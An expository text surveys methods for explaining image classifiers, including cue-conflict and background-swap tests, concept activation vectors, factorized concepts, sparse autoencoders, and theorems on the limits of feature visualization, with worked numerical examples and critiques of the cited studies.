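The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy on images with reduced texture but only 28% on images with shuffled small patches. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training more than doubled the 28% without changing the architecture, which suggests that much of the accuracy loss on shuffled images comes from training.

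Comparisons between columns are weaker than they look because the treatments differ in strength. On 800 ImageNet photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only 18% of the shape. Part of the gap between 0.80 and 0.28 may therefore reflect the stronger treatment. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates new edges between patches, which could disturb a network for reasons other than the loss of shape. They report similar patterns with Gaussian blur, which left 35% of the texture but also weakened shape more than the bilateral filter did. Comparisons within a column are safer because the networks and people saw the same images. Without fine texture, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy and people lost 2%, so the network still depended on texture more than people did.

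Classes also differ from the average. For 88% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, losing local shape reduced accuracy more than losing texture did. Exceptions included zebras, which depended unusually little on local shape, as well as corn, spider's webs and stone walls. The kind of image matters too. Networks for satellite and aerial photographs lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced, and several medical networks depended heavily on colour.

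Kim and colleagues agree that cue-conflict images are flawed but object that the suppression test doesn't fully account for low-level texture. They asked 88 people to name the shape or texture in each image. Agreement on the textures in the cue-conflict images was 0.29, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. People may therefore have preferred shape in 2019 partly because they couldn't tell what the textures were.

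Their other objection is to the ratio. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape bias as one that identifies 80% and 20%. When they stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the shape bias on cue-conflict images rose even though the networks were only becoming less accurate. They instead show a network clean shapes and clean textures from 20 classes and average 1/rank of the correct class among all of the network's classes, so second place counts as 0.5 and hundredth place as 0.01. By this measure, a ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, almost exactly neutral, so 0.77 poorly describes how these networks recognize ordinary photographs. But they chose ten classes with distinctive shapes and ten others with distinctive textures, and a different choice could change the 0.49.

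### The same animal on a different background

A background swap tests whether a classifier uses an object's surroundings. Researchers cut the object out of one photograph, paste it onto the background of another and compare the class scores. This reveals differences between classifiers that typical images and prototypes miss. In the stripes-and-grass example, the typical images of both classifiers show stripes on grass. But if an image has 2 units of stripes and 1.6 of grass, changing the grass to −1.6 leaves the score 2x₁ at 4 and lowers the score x₁ + x₂ from 3.6 to 0.4. A swap also distinguishes a neuron that responds to stripes anywhere from one that requires grass around them.

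Pasting can itself lower the score because it leaves unnatural outlines and mismatched lighting. A sensible control is to paste the zebra onto a different piece of grassland. If the score falls by 1 point there and by 4 on snow, only about 3 points are due to the change from grass to snow. Showing the classifier the background without the animal also tests whether the grass alone is enough for a high zebra score.

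The Waterbirds dataset mentioned earlier mixes birds and backgrounds in this way. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, describe an even simpler case, a square on a plain background. The label depends only on the square's brightness, but the background's brightness is correlated with it in the training images. The network learned to use the background, which covers more pixels. An experimenter can set the two brightnesses separately, without cutting or pasting.

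### From a successful edit to a learned feature

An automatic edit usually changes several things in a picture, so a successful counterfactual can include changes that the classifier ignores. Favoring realistic images makes this more likely. In the toy example, suppose we start from the average image, (0, 0), and want to reach the class threshold at 1 unit of stripes. The closest image that reaches it is (1, 0). If we instead minimize half the squared distance minus log p(x′), which weights closeness and realism equally, the best image is (1, 0.59). The edit has added grass because natural images with stripes tend to have it, even though this classifier ignores grass.

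The remedy is to undo the changes one at a time. Without the added grass, the score stays at 2, and without the added stripes, it returns to 0. This takes more work with real photographs, but a person can often restore one region or repeat the edit while keeping part of the image unchanged. If two changes matter only in combination, undoing either one will restore the original class, so the person also needs to try each change alone.

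Sometimes a single edit separates features that usually occur together. Bender and colleagues discuss a classifier for blond hair trained on CelebA, where blond men are rare. When the program searched for a version of a blond woman that the classifier would label non-blond, it sometimes produced a blond man. The class changed while the hair stayed blond, so the classifier must have used something other than hair colour. A dark-haired man would also have been a valid and realistic result, but it would not have shown whether the classifier was responding to hair or sex. The same researchers also use such images, with corrected labels, to retrain the classifier. Edits can also show that a classifier responds to an object's size or the overall colour balance, which heatmaps miss.

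A feature may matter to the classifier even if no edit contains it, because a generative model can draw only what it has learned to draw. Bender and colleagues mention networks for tissue images that encode differences between scanners and between laboratories' methods of preparing samples. If the generator was trained on images from just one scanner, it can't change the scanner's traces to show that the class depends on them, and the method will search for another edit that changes the class. Even a generator trained on images from more than one scanner may remove a faint pattern as noise.

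Adversarial noise accurately shows a change that alters the classifier's output, but the realistic methods filter it out. An engineer who wants to know how someone could fool the classifier needs to see it. A realistic counterfactual shows one visible change that was enough to change the class of one photograph. Finding out whether the classifier generally relies on flowers to recognize bees requires adding flowers to many photographs, removing them from many others, and counting how often the class changes.

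## Directions and sparse features inside the network, and their effect on a class

Researchers can test how a feature affects a class by editing the network's activations and measuring how the class score changes. They don't have to edit the photograph, for example by cutting out a zebra or repainting its stripes, but they need to know which activations represent the feature.

Single neurons are the obvious features to study, and in some cases they work well. For example, in 2020 Bau and colleagues removed 20 neurons from a scene classifier, which affected its recognition of ski resorts far more than its recognition of other scenes.

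In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues traced how the weights of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, produce a neuron that detects cars. The neuron takes input from neurons in the previous layer that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise its activation at the top of its field of view and reduce it at the bottom, and wheels do the opposite, so an upright car activates the neuron more than an overturned one. Olah and colleagues call such a group of connected neurons a circuit. Because the weights are part of the network's computation, they are direct evidence of how the car neuron works, but they don't show how much it matters for any class.

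In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, rather than keeping it in a neuron just for cars. Setting one of these shared neurons to zero would remove only part of the car signal and would also disrupt the dog signal.

### More features than neurons

Superposition would explain this mixing. For example, a layer with only two neurons could represent stripes, wheels and feathers by giving each feature its own direction. A feature's direction is the pair of activations it produces at strength 1, before the network replaces negative values with zero.

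| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Wheels | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Feathers | 0 | −1 |

Neuron 2 has the same activation for stripes and wheels, so it is polysemantic. Although neither neuron identifies stripes alone, the next layer can measure them along a direction that combines both neurons, by multiplying the two activations by 0.87 and 0.5 and adding the products. The result is 1 for stripes and −0.5 for wheels or feathers, so replacing negative values with zero leaves a positive value only for stripes.

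Superposition works less well when features occur together, so it is useful only if few are present at a time. For example, if stripes and wheels are both present at strength 1, the activations are (0, 1), and each feature measures 0.5 instead of 1.

In a real layer with 768 neurons, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of only about 0.036. If 20 other features are present at strength 1, they typically shift a feature's measured strength by about 0.16. Such a layer can represent many more than 768 features if the network tolerates small errors.

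The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that features correspond to directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list three conditions that researchers use to look for such features: there are many more directions than neurons, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and few features are active at a time. They argue that a set of directions can meet all three conditions without meaning anything to a person. The random rotation of a layer in AlexNet showed that neurons are not arbitrary directions.

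### Directions for concepts that people choose

The simplest way to find a direction is to collect examples of the feature. TCAV, a method from 2018, takes pictures of a concept, such as striped cloth, and a set of random pictures. It records one layer's activations f(x) for every picture and fits a linear boundary between the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, pointing to the concept's side.

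If h is the part of the network that computes the class score from the layer, the effect of the concept on the class for image x is the directional derivative

∇h(f(x)) · v

The directional derivative measures how fast the class score rises as the activations move in the direction of the concept, v. Suppose the layer has two neurons, and the activations form round clusters of equal size, centred on (5, 4) for striped cloth and (1, 1) for random pictures. The boundary between the clusters is perpendicular to the line joining their centres, so v is (4, 3) divided by its length, or (0.8, 0.6). If the gradients of the zebra score for three zebra photographs are (2, 0), (1, −2) and (0.5, 1), the directional derivatives along v are 1.6, −0.4 and 1.0.

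TCAV reports the share of a class's images with a positive derivative, here two thirds. This share does not measure how strong the effect is. Because one can fit a boundary between any two sets of pictures, TCAV also repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the concept's pictures and checks whether the real concept gives a different result.

The vector also reflects whatever accompanies the concept in the examples. Suppose someone represents "grass" for the stripes-and-grass classifier, whose score is 2x₁, with savannah photographs that have 3 more units of stripes and 4 more of grass than random pictures. With round clusters, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the derivative along v is 1.2, so grass appears to raise the score even though the score doesn't depend on it. Adding photographs of lawns without stripes would turn the vector towards grass alone.

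Methods of this kind need a set of images labelled with concepts, which *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (2023) calls a probe dataset. They explain the network only in terms of those concepts, so they would not reveal an unexpected feature, such as a copyright notice, unless someone had thought to collect pictures of it.

### Concepts that the program finds

ACE, the method in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), cuts a class's photographs into segments, groups similar segments and uses TCAV to rank the groups. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The researchers looked at 50 training images of the class and found a jersey in 48 of them. The network also predicted "zebra" for a picture that contained only black and white stripes.

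*CRAFT* (2023) uses non-negative matrix factorization. It passes many crops of a class's images through the network and stacks their activations into a matrix A, with one row per crop. It then looks for two matrices U and W without negative entries that minimize

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖²

The columns of W are the concept directions, and each row of U gives the amount of each concept in one crop. For example, if the directions are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), a crop with activations (4, 3, 2) contains 2 units of the first and 1 of the second. *CRAFT* can repeat the procedure to divide a concept into narrower ones. To rank the concepts, it varies their amounts at random and calculates how much of the variation in the output each one accounts for. The results, called Sobol indices, are never negative, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the score.

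The LENS Project, a website based on CRAFT and MACO, shows the ten most important concepts that a ResNet-50 uses for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam and patterns of latte art, but also the cup's handle, which the project describes as a bias. The site gives each concept's importance as the percentage it contributes to the sum of the class scores over all images that the network assigns to the class.

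If the concepts come from the last layer before the scores, one can calculate this share directly. Suppose the class weights are (2, 1, 0.5). One unit of the concept (2, 1, 0) adds 5 points to the score, and one unit of (0, 1, 2) adds 2. An image with 2 units of the first and 1 of the second gets 10 + 2 = 12 points, and an image with 4 units of the second alone gets 8. The scores sum to 20, of which each concept contributes 10, or 50%. This calculation ignores any constant in the score and the factorization error. The percentages are harder to interpret if some contributions are negative. For example, contributions of 12 and −4 would give shares of 150% and −50%.

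### A basketball without a ball

If the concepts found for a class are correct, pictures of them should be enough to make the network predict that class. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) tested this on ImageNet classifiers. They took up to 60 images that the network assigned to a class, kept the activations that contributed positively to the class score, and weighted each by its contribution. They factorized the result into six concepts, found the dataset crop that best matched each one, and stacked the six crops into a single picture.

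A ResNet-50 assigned the stacked picture to the intended class for 94.1% of the 1,000 classes. Because a crop from a basketball photograph may contain part of a basketball, the researchers also ran a stricter version, using only crops from photographs that the network had assigned to other classes. This test still succeeded for 71.0% of classes. The crops for "basketball" came from photographs that the network had labelled balloon, racket, volleyball, wooden spoon and rugby ball. A later version needed only two crops and succeeded for 911 classes. For "basketball", one crop showed a numbered jersey and the other showed feet on a hall floor, and together they produced a confidence of 0.87 for the class.

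This agrees with ACE's result on jerseys and is good evidence that the network can recognize basketball from its surroundings. The overall success rate is less impressive because a ResNet-50 computes the class score as a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activations, averaged over all positions. Crops with activations like those that raise the score should therefore raise it almost automatically. With concepts from an earlier layer, the stricter test succeeded for only 30.0% of classes. The test also doesn't show that the network needs a jersey to recognize basketball. Testing that would require removing the jerseys from ordinary basketball photographs.

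### Why one class and not another

The concepts with the largest shares often fail to distinguish a class from similar ones. A snout may strongly support "beagle" but support "English foxhound" just as much. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) therefore divides the difference between two class scores among the concepts, using integrated gradients that start from an image representation with none of the concepts. If a concept adds 5 points to the beagle score and 6 to the foxhound score, its importance for beagle over foxhound is −1, even though it raises the beagle score.

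In a ResNet-50 with ten concepts per class, one of the beagle concepts favoured the foxhound. Another was important for beagles in general but mattered much less for telling the two breeds apart. Much of the evidence raised both breeds' scores and cancelled out, which may help explain why the network often confuses them. For beagles and Rhodesian ridgebacks, which the network confuses less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

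To check the rankings, Visser and colleagues removed the top-ranked concepts from the activations for 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the two classes' scores more than removing random concepts. Removing the concepts that favoured the rival class also had a larger effect than removing those with the highest ordinary importance.

Herdt and Otero Baguer compare classes by fitting a linear boundary between activations that support one class and those that support the other. They applied this to Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies in an adversarially robust ResNet-50. Analyzing each class separately gave nearly indistinguishable concepts, mostly noses, eyes, ears and fur. The comparison added three concepts for the malamute: dog feet on grass, grass, and what looked like the tops of human heads.

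They then pasted a person into 60 photographs that the network had labelled as huskies.

| Photographs | Average probability of husky | Average probability of malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch in the same place | 0.342 | 0.189 |

The black patch did not raise the malamute probability, so covering part of the photograph does not explain the effect. But the person came from a photograph the network had labelled a malamute, and the researchers used the same person every time. Testing with several people from unrelated photographs would make the result more convincing.

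A direction that separates two classes does not always control the decision. Moving activations along it towards another class switched the robust network's prediction to that class for 79.5% of the pairs, but switched the ordinary ResNet-50's prediction for only 34.3%. These figures use the best of ten distances and require an average confidence of at least 0.1.

### Sparse autoencoders

The factorizations above describe each class with six or ten concepts. A sparse autoencoder instead learns one dictionary of thousands of directions for a whole layer and uses only a few for each image or patch. Its encoder turns the activations a into feature strengths z, and its decoder tries to rebuild a from them:

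z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c))

â = W_dec z + b

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest values. With k = 2, for example, the strengths (3, 0.2, 1.1, 0.7) become (3, 0, 1.1, 0). Training adjusts both weight matrices and the constants b and c to minimize the reconstruction loss, ‖a − â‖². Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Some autoencoders replace TopK with a penalty on the sum or average of the strengths, which also pushes most of them to zero.

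Suppose an autoencoder has learned the directions for stripes, wheels and feathers in the two-neuron layer, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has constants of zero. If an image has only 2 units of stripes, the encoder outputs (2, 0, 0) and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly. If the image also has 1 unit of wheels, the encoder outputs (1.5, 0, 0), so it misses the wheels completely, and the squared error is 0.75. Interference is unusually strong with two neurons, but the same kind of error can occur in larger layers.

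There are two common ways to measure how a feature affects a class. If feature i has strength z_i and direction d_i, activation times gradient is

z_i (∇s · d_i)

where s is the class score. For a strength of 2 and a score that rises by 0.5 per unit along the direction, this is 1 point. The other way is to set z_i to zero, decode the result and run the rest of the network. If the score depends linearly on the activations, both methods give the same number. They can differ greatly if it doesn't, as with the score min(x, 1) discussed earlier, whose gradient misses the feature at x = 2.

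When a feature is removed from an autoencoder's reconstruction, the reconstruction's errors also change the class score. The score should therefore be compared with the score from a reconstruction that keeps the feature. One can also subtract the feature's contribution, z_i d_i (its activation times its decoder direction), from the original activations.

Visser and colleagues remove a concept by projecting the activations so that nothing remains along its direction, which can also weaken other concepts. In the two-neuron layer, projecting out stripes from an image with only wheels lowers the measured strength of the wheels from 1 to 0.75. Setting the autoencoder's stripe feature to zero would change nothing for this image, because the feature is already zero.

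### Landing gear and aircraft windows

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effects of individual features in a network that recognizes 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The network's last feature layer has 768 channels at each of 49 positions. The autoencoder had 8,192 features, enforced sparsity with a penalty instead of TopK, and reproduced 99.8% of the variance in the activations.

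Sharma selected eight features by hand. The image patches that activated them most mainly showed parts such as rear landing gear, fuselage windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, he took the 50 test patches that activated it most and either blurred the 3 by 3 region around the patch or removed the feature at all positions.

| Change | Average fall in the correct class's score | Photographs whose predicted class changed |
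|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0% |
| Remove a random feature at all positions | 0.000 | 0% |

Blurring the region had about 46 times the effect of removing the feature. The blur destroys everything in up to nine positions, including many other features, so it shows that the region matters but provides little evidence about the feature itself. Removing the feature measures its own contribution. The most influential of the eight features, which responded to wings and engines of the Boeing 747, contributed only 0.237 points.

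The random features are a weak control because most of the 8,192 features are probably inactive in any given photograph, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. Comparing each feature with another active feature would better show whether its effect is unusual.

Bau and colleagues got much larger effects by removing neurons, but they removed them in groups and chose the ones that mattered most for the class. Sharma removed features one at a time and chose them partly for looking recognizable. The difference therefore doesn't show that sparse features matter less than neurons.

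### Features trained to fit classes

An ordinary autoencoder receives no class labels, so researchers must work out afterwards which features belong to which class. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains the dictionary together with a table that assigns features to classes. A feature can belong to several classes, but a fixed budget limits the total number of assignments. For each training image, the program calculates the share of active features assigned to each class. If 6 of the 8 active features in a zebra image are assigned to "zebra", the zebra share is 0.75. Training raises the correct class's share relative to the others.

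ClasSAE was tested on CLIP's representations of ImageNet images, with 16,384 features. The table below compares it with two ordinary autoencoders and with a version of ClasSAE trained on shuffled labels. BatchTopK works like TopK but shares the limit on active features across a batch of images. Edit scores are high when removing the features chosen for a class disrupts that class but not others.

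| Measure | BatchTopK | Autoencoder with a penalty | ClasSAE | ClasSAE, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.973 | 0.899 | 0.934 | 0.977 |
| Agreement of the feature-class table with new images | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.822 | 0.017 |
| Accuracy when classifying with the table | 0.002 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.001 |
| Edit score, 20 features | 0.450 | 0.428 | 0.082 | 0.453 |
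| Edit score, 600 features | 0.051 | 0.432 | 0.513 | 0.052 |

Using labels in training made the table much more reliable but reconstruction somewhat worse. It also spread each class over more features, so removing 20 features had little effect and removing 600 worked best. The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. BatchTopK reproduces 97% of the variance, so its features probably contain plenty of class information that this scoring method doesn't use. The autoencoder with a penalty, trained without labels, did slightly better than ClasSAE, although a variant of ClasSAE reached 0.799.

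The table shows which features are associated with a class, not which ones raise a classifier's score. Stępień and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the best table for a simpler version of their objective assigns a feature to a class when the feature is sufficiently more common in that class's images than in other images. The table could therefore assign grass to "zebra" even if a classifier gave grass no weight.

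### Raising and lowering a feature

A measured effect on a class doesn't show what the feature represents, and its top images may leave several possibilities open. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, therefore change a feature's strength and turn the altered activations back into a picture. For a patch with activations h, they compute

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z_i d_i

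The factor γ multiplies the feature's strength, so γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. If the strength is 2, γ = 3 adds 4 units of the feature's direction. The method changes only the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's total activation. A pretrained decoder then generates the image. For one feature, the images that activated it most showed birds with pale tails, but the birds also had similar poses. Strengthening the feature turned the tail white, which suggested that the feature represents tail colour.

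The researchers tested such pictures on 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and vision network. A language model received some evidence about a feature and had to pick which of two new images activated the feature more. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the results for DINOv3 on a bird dataset and on ImageNet.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
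|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and altered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and images with low activation | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding the altered pictures to the other two kinds of image helped in seven of eight settings, but never by more than 1.8 points. Low-activation images, which need no decoder, usually helped more. The judge was also a language model, so the results don't show how much people would learn from the pictures.

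The altered pictures don't always show the intended change. When Gu and colleagues passed them through the network again, the feature had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. The figure was 87.0% for features of the class token, which collects information from the whole image. The decoder can't draw the class token, so they used activation times gradient to find patch features that influenced it and changed those together. This connects local properties such as colour and shape to a feature of the whole image. Connecting them to a class score would require the same calculation with a classifier at the end.

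### Different runs, random directions and mixed features

Stępień and colleagues cite studies in which autoencoders with different random starts or settings learned substantially different dictionaries. For instance, if the activations for a striped cat are the sum of a cat direction and a stripe direction, one autoencoder may learn the two separately and another may learn a single "striped cat" feature. Both rebuild the activations exactly, and the second needs only one active feature. If cats add 1 point to a class score and stripes add 3, we would measure two effects with the first autoencoder and a single effect of 4 points with the second.

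A dictionary is therefore only one possible list of what a network has learned. But the measured effect of a direction remains valid even if another run would not have found that direction. Labels can also narrow the choice of dictionary, as in ClasSAE. Its scores barely varied across five random starts, although different dictionaries could produce similar scores.

Another objection is that random directions often look meaningful too, as *Feature Visualization* found. A network gives similar images similar activations, so the images that score highest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Edit scores can also mislead. ClasSAE's control, a version with shuffled labels, learned no real assignment of features to classes, yet it reproduced the most variance of the four autoencoders in the table above and had the best score for removing 20 features.

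The best reply is to compare effects on the classifier with those of suitable random controls. Visser and colleagues did this for the order of the concepts in a test on 202 class pairs, where a random order changed the scores less. Both orders used the same concepts, so the test does not check the directions themselves. A stricter test would replace the whole dictionary with random directions and repeat the removals.

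The third problem is that a single feature often still responds to several concepts. None of Sharma's eight features responded to just one aircraft part, and the one for landing gear also responded to engines. Chiaburu and colleagues examined the problem across 27 combinations of three kinds of autoencoder, three vision networks and three datasets. They captioned the parts of images that activated a feature, then used a language model to guess the concept and predict the feature's activations on other images from their captions. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the combinations, although all the autoencoders reproduced about 89% or more of the variance.

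Reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to how interpretable the features are. Most of the other measures Chiaburu and colleagues compared, such as the similarity between the dictionary's directions, also did not agree with this score or with each other. The low scores may come partly from the captions, which can omit what a feature responds to. In a small survey, people's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's, with an uncertainty range of 0.13 to 0.87. Some of the autoencoders were also hardly sparse. The basic kind used about half of its features at a time, whereas the kind with the highest scores used less than 1%.

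A mixed feature can still be faithful to the network. A classifier doesn't have to represent landing gear separately from the engine beside it, and if the two together help it recognize a Boeing 737, only the label "landing gear" is wrong. The feature's effect on the class score doesn't depend on that label, but it may depend on other features that carry the same evidence, so Sharma suggests removing related features in groups.

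## What can be proved about reliability

Experiments test an interpretability method on a few networks, and the results often don't carry over to others. A proof can cover every network of a given kind. The main theorems about feature visualization and attribution show that two networks can behave very differently and still produce the same pictures or attributions, so nobody can predict a network's behaviour from these alone.

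### What the best and worst images leave open

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) treats feature visualization as a prediction problem. Let f(x) be a neuron's activation or a class probability for image x, scaled so that f and every pixel value lie between 0 and 1. A perfect optimizer finds one image with the highest value of f and one with the lowest. A person is given both images and their values, and has to predict f for other images. The assumption of a perfect optimizer favours feature visualization, because real optimizers often miss the highest value.

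Without looking at the images, one can always guess the midpoint between the two values and be wrong by at most half the range. The images help only if using them guarantees a smaller error.

Suppose an image has a single feature x, the amount of stripes, which ranges from 0 to 1. A strict neuron has the activation x²⁰, and a sensitive neuron has the activation 1 − (1 − x)²⁰.

| Stripes | Strict neuron | Sensitive neuron |
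|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both activations rise from 0 to 1, so the two neurons have the same worst and best images. But a half-striped image leaves the strict neuron almost inactive and activates the sensitive one almost fully. Any prediction for that image is wrong by at least about 0.5 for one of the neurons, which is no better than guessing the midpoint. The disagreement extends well beyond this image, since the two activations differ by 0.90 on average over the whole range.

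Linear scores can cause the same problem once there are two features. Take a stripe classifier with the score 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and a grass classifier with the score 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, where x₁ is the amount of stripes, x₂ is the amount of grass, and both lie between 0 and 1. Both scores have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1). But for an image with full stripes and no grass, (1, 0), the stripe classifier gives 0.9 and the grass classifier 0.1. The highest- and lowest-scoring images therefore can't show which feature matters more to a classifier.

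In their proof for functions of this form, Geirhos and colleagues treat the weights as recoverable whenever the worst image is (0, 0). The example shows that the weights cannot be recovered if the best image is (1, 1), because the two images and their values then determine only the sum of the weights. The negative result is therefore slightly broader than the paper claims.

Many optimizers penalize the image's length, which gives different images for the two classifiers. Maximizing the score minus half the squared length gives (0.9, 0.1) for the stripe classifier and (0.1, 0.9) for the grass classifier, which are exactly their weights. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that such a penalty could make functions of this simple form predictable. The penalty also distinguishes the strict neuron, whose best image still has 1 unit of stripes, from the sensitive one, whose best image now has 0.21.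 But many other curves have their penalized maximum at 0.21, so the image still doesn't determine the neuron's activation on other images.

### Three levels of prediction

Predicting f(x) exactly may be too much to ask, so Geirhos and colleagues consider two easier tasks as well: predicting it to within a chosen error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the highest value or the lowest. They also vary how much the person knows about f beforehand.

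| What the person knows about f | Exact value | Approximate value | Closer to highest or lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize its average error on some data | No | No | No |
| It consists of straight pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No | No |
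| It changes at most at a known rate L | No | No | Only for small L |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that, whatever rule is used to turn the images into predictions, nearly any function f of that kind has the same best and worst images as another function of the same kind for which the rule fails. Some predictions can still be correct. In most rows, the rule's error for that other function is at least half the range on some image, so using the images can't guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint.

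Knowing that f is a neural network doesn't help, because a large enough network can compute any function made of straight pieces. One network can stay near 0 up to the halfway point and then climb, while another climbs at once and then levels off. Training doesn't rule out either curve if the data can be anything, because labeling each training image positive with a probability equal to a curve's height at that image makes that curve the best possible answer.

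Convexity helps a little, because a convex function has to stay on or below the straight line between its ends. This lowers the guaranteed error from half the range to a quarter. But x and x³ are both convex between x = 0 and x = 1, and both rise from 0 to 1. At x = 0.7 they equal 0.7 and about 0.34, so one is closer to the highest value and the other to the lowest.

A limit on how fast f changes is potentially more useful. If f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and its slope can't exceed 1, then f(x) must equal x. If the slope can reach 2, f could stay at 0 until x = 0.5 or already reach 1 by then, so the midpoint guess is again the best available. Ordinary image classifiers far exceed such limits. Suppose an adversarial change of one brightness level out of 255 moves a class probability from 0.05 to 0.95. That is a change of 0.9 over a distance of 1/255, or a rate of about 230.

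The argument also applies to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave differently near those peaks. Several top images may contain more information than one optimized image, but they don't determine the function.

### Do visualizations activate the same neurons as photographs?

None of this shows that feature visualization misleads anyone about an actual network, so Geirhos and colleagues tested an ordinary GoogLeNet (Inception-V1) with the method from *Feature Visualization*. They visualized neurons in the last layer because each one stands for a known class. If an image optimized for "airplane" explains how the network recognizes airplanes, it should activate many of the same neurons in the earlier layers as photographs of airplanes do.

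For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for pairs of images. Some pairs were two photographs from the same class, some were two photographs from different classes, and some were a visualization and a photograph from its class. They then rescaled the results so that same-class photographs scored 1 and different-class photographs scored 0. For example, if the correlations were 0.5 for same-class photographs, 0.3 for different-class photographs and 0.32 for visualizations, the visualizations would score 0.1.

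The test used ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each, and only photographs that the network classified correctly. Even for these, the researchers computed only a sample of the possible correlations, because comparing photographs from all 1,000 classes in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years.

In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that an airplane visualization was about as similar to airplane photographs as photographs of cats or pizza were. The similarity rose in the last third, which isn't surprising, because the optimizer had directly maximized a neuron at the end of the network. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

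An ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain why visualizations follow a different path through the network than photographs do. The researchers repeated the calculation with photographs from ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for networks, and NINCO, which contains only objects that belong to no ImageNet class. Except in the last few layers, same-class photographs in both collections were still much more similar to each other than the visualizations were to photographs. The difference could still arise because visualizations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

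Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images, which is a strong claim to base on one network and one visualization method. The correlation also depends on where things are in the image. The largest layer has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position, so a visualization that scatters wings and engines across the frame could score poorly even if it activates the right channels. Averaging each channel over all positions first would show how much of the gap comes from the layout. If a large gap remained in the middle layers, where neurons respond to parts of objects, the visualizations would be hard to defend.

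Passing this test wouldn't prove a visualization trustworthy, just as passing the test that scrambles a network's weights doesn't prove a heatmap trustworthy. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to grass in a dataset where every cow stands on grass. A visualization with realistic cows on grass would activate the same neurons as the photographs and pass, but it wouldn't reveal that the cows are irrelevant. This limit matters most for methods with strong priors. VITAL, which optimizes an image to reproduce the activations of photographs, would probably score well partly because its objective is close to what the test measures.

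### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorems concern worst cases. They prove that a misleading function exists among all the functions a network could compute, but training on photographs doesn't choose among those functions at random. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are very simple, so training could easily produce them. They acknowledge that nobody knows how often it does, and that finding out would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data.

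Experiments give the reply some support, because people who see visualizations of a neuron can predict better than chance which of two photographs activates it more. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this doesn't contradict the theorems. A person's way of interpreting the visualizations may work for one neuron, but another possible neuron has the same visualizations and would make the person's predictions wrong, and the person can't tell in advance which neuron they are looking at.

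Feature visualizations don't logically determine how a neuron will respond to other images, but the same is true of any finite set of observations. A classifier's predictions on 50,000 test photographs don't logically determine its prediction on the next one. Most people still treat test accuracy as informative because they assume that the next photograph resembles the others. The theorems show that feature visualization needs a similar assumption, for example that a neuron's activation falls off gradually as an image departs from the optimized one, but they don't show that the assumption is false for trained networks. The path test is more worrying because it suggests that visualizations and photographs have little in common inside the network, which makes it riskier to infer the response to one from the response to the other.

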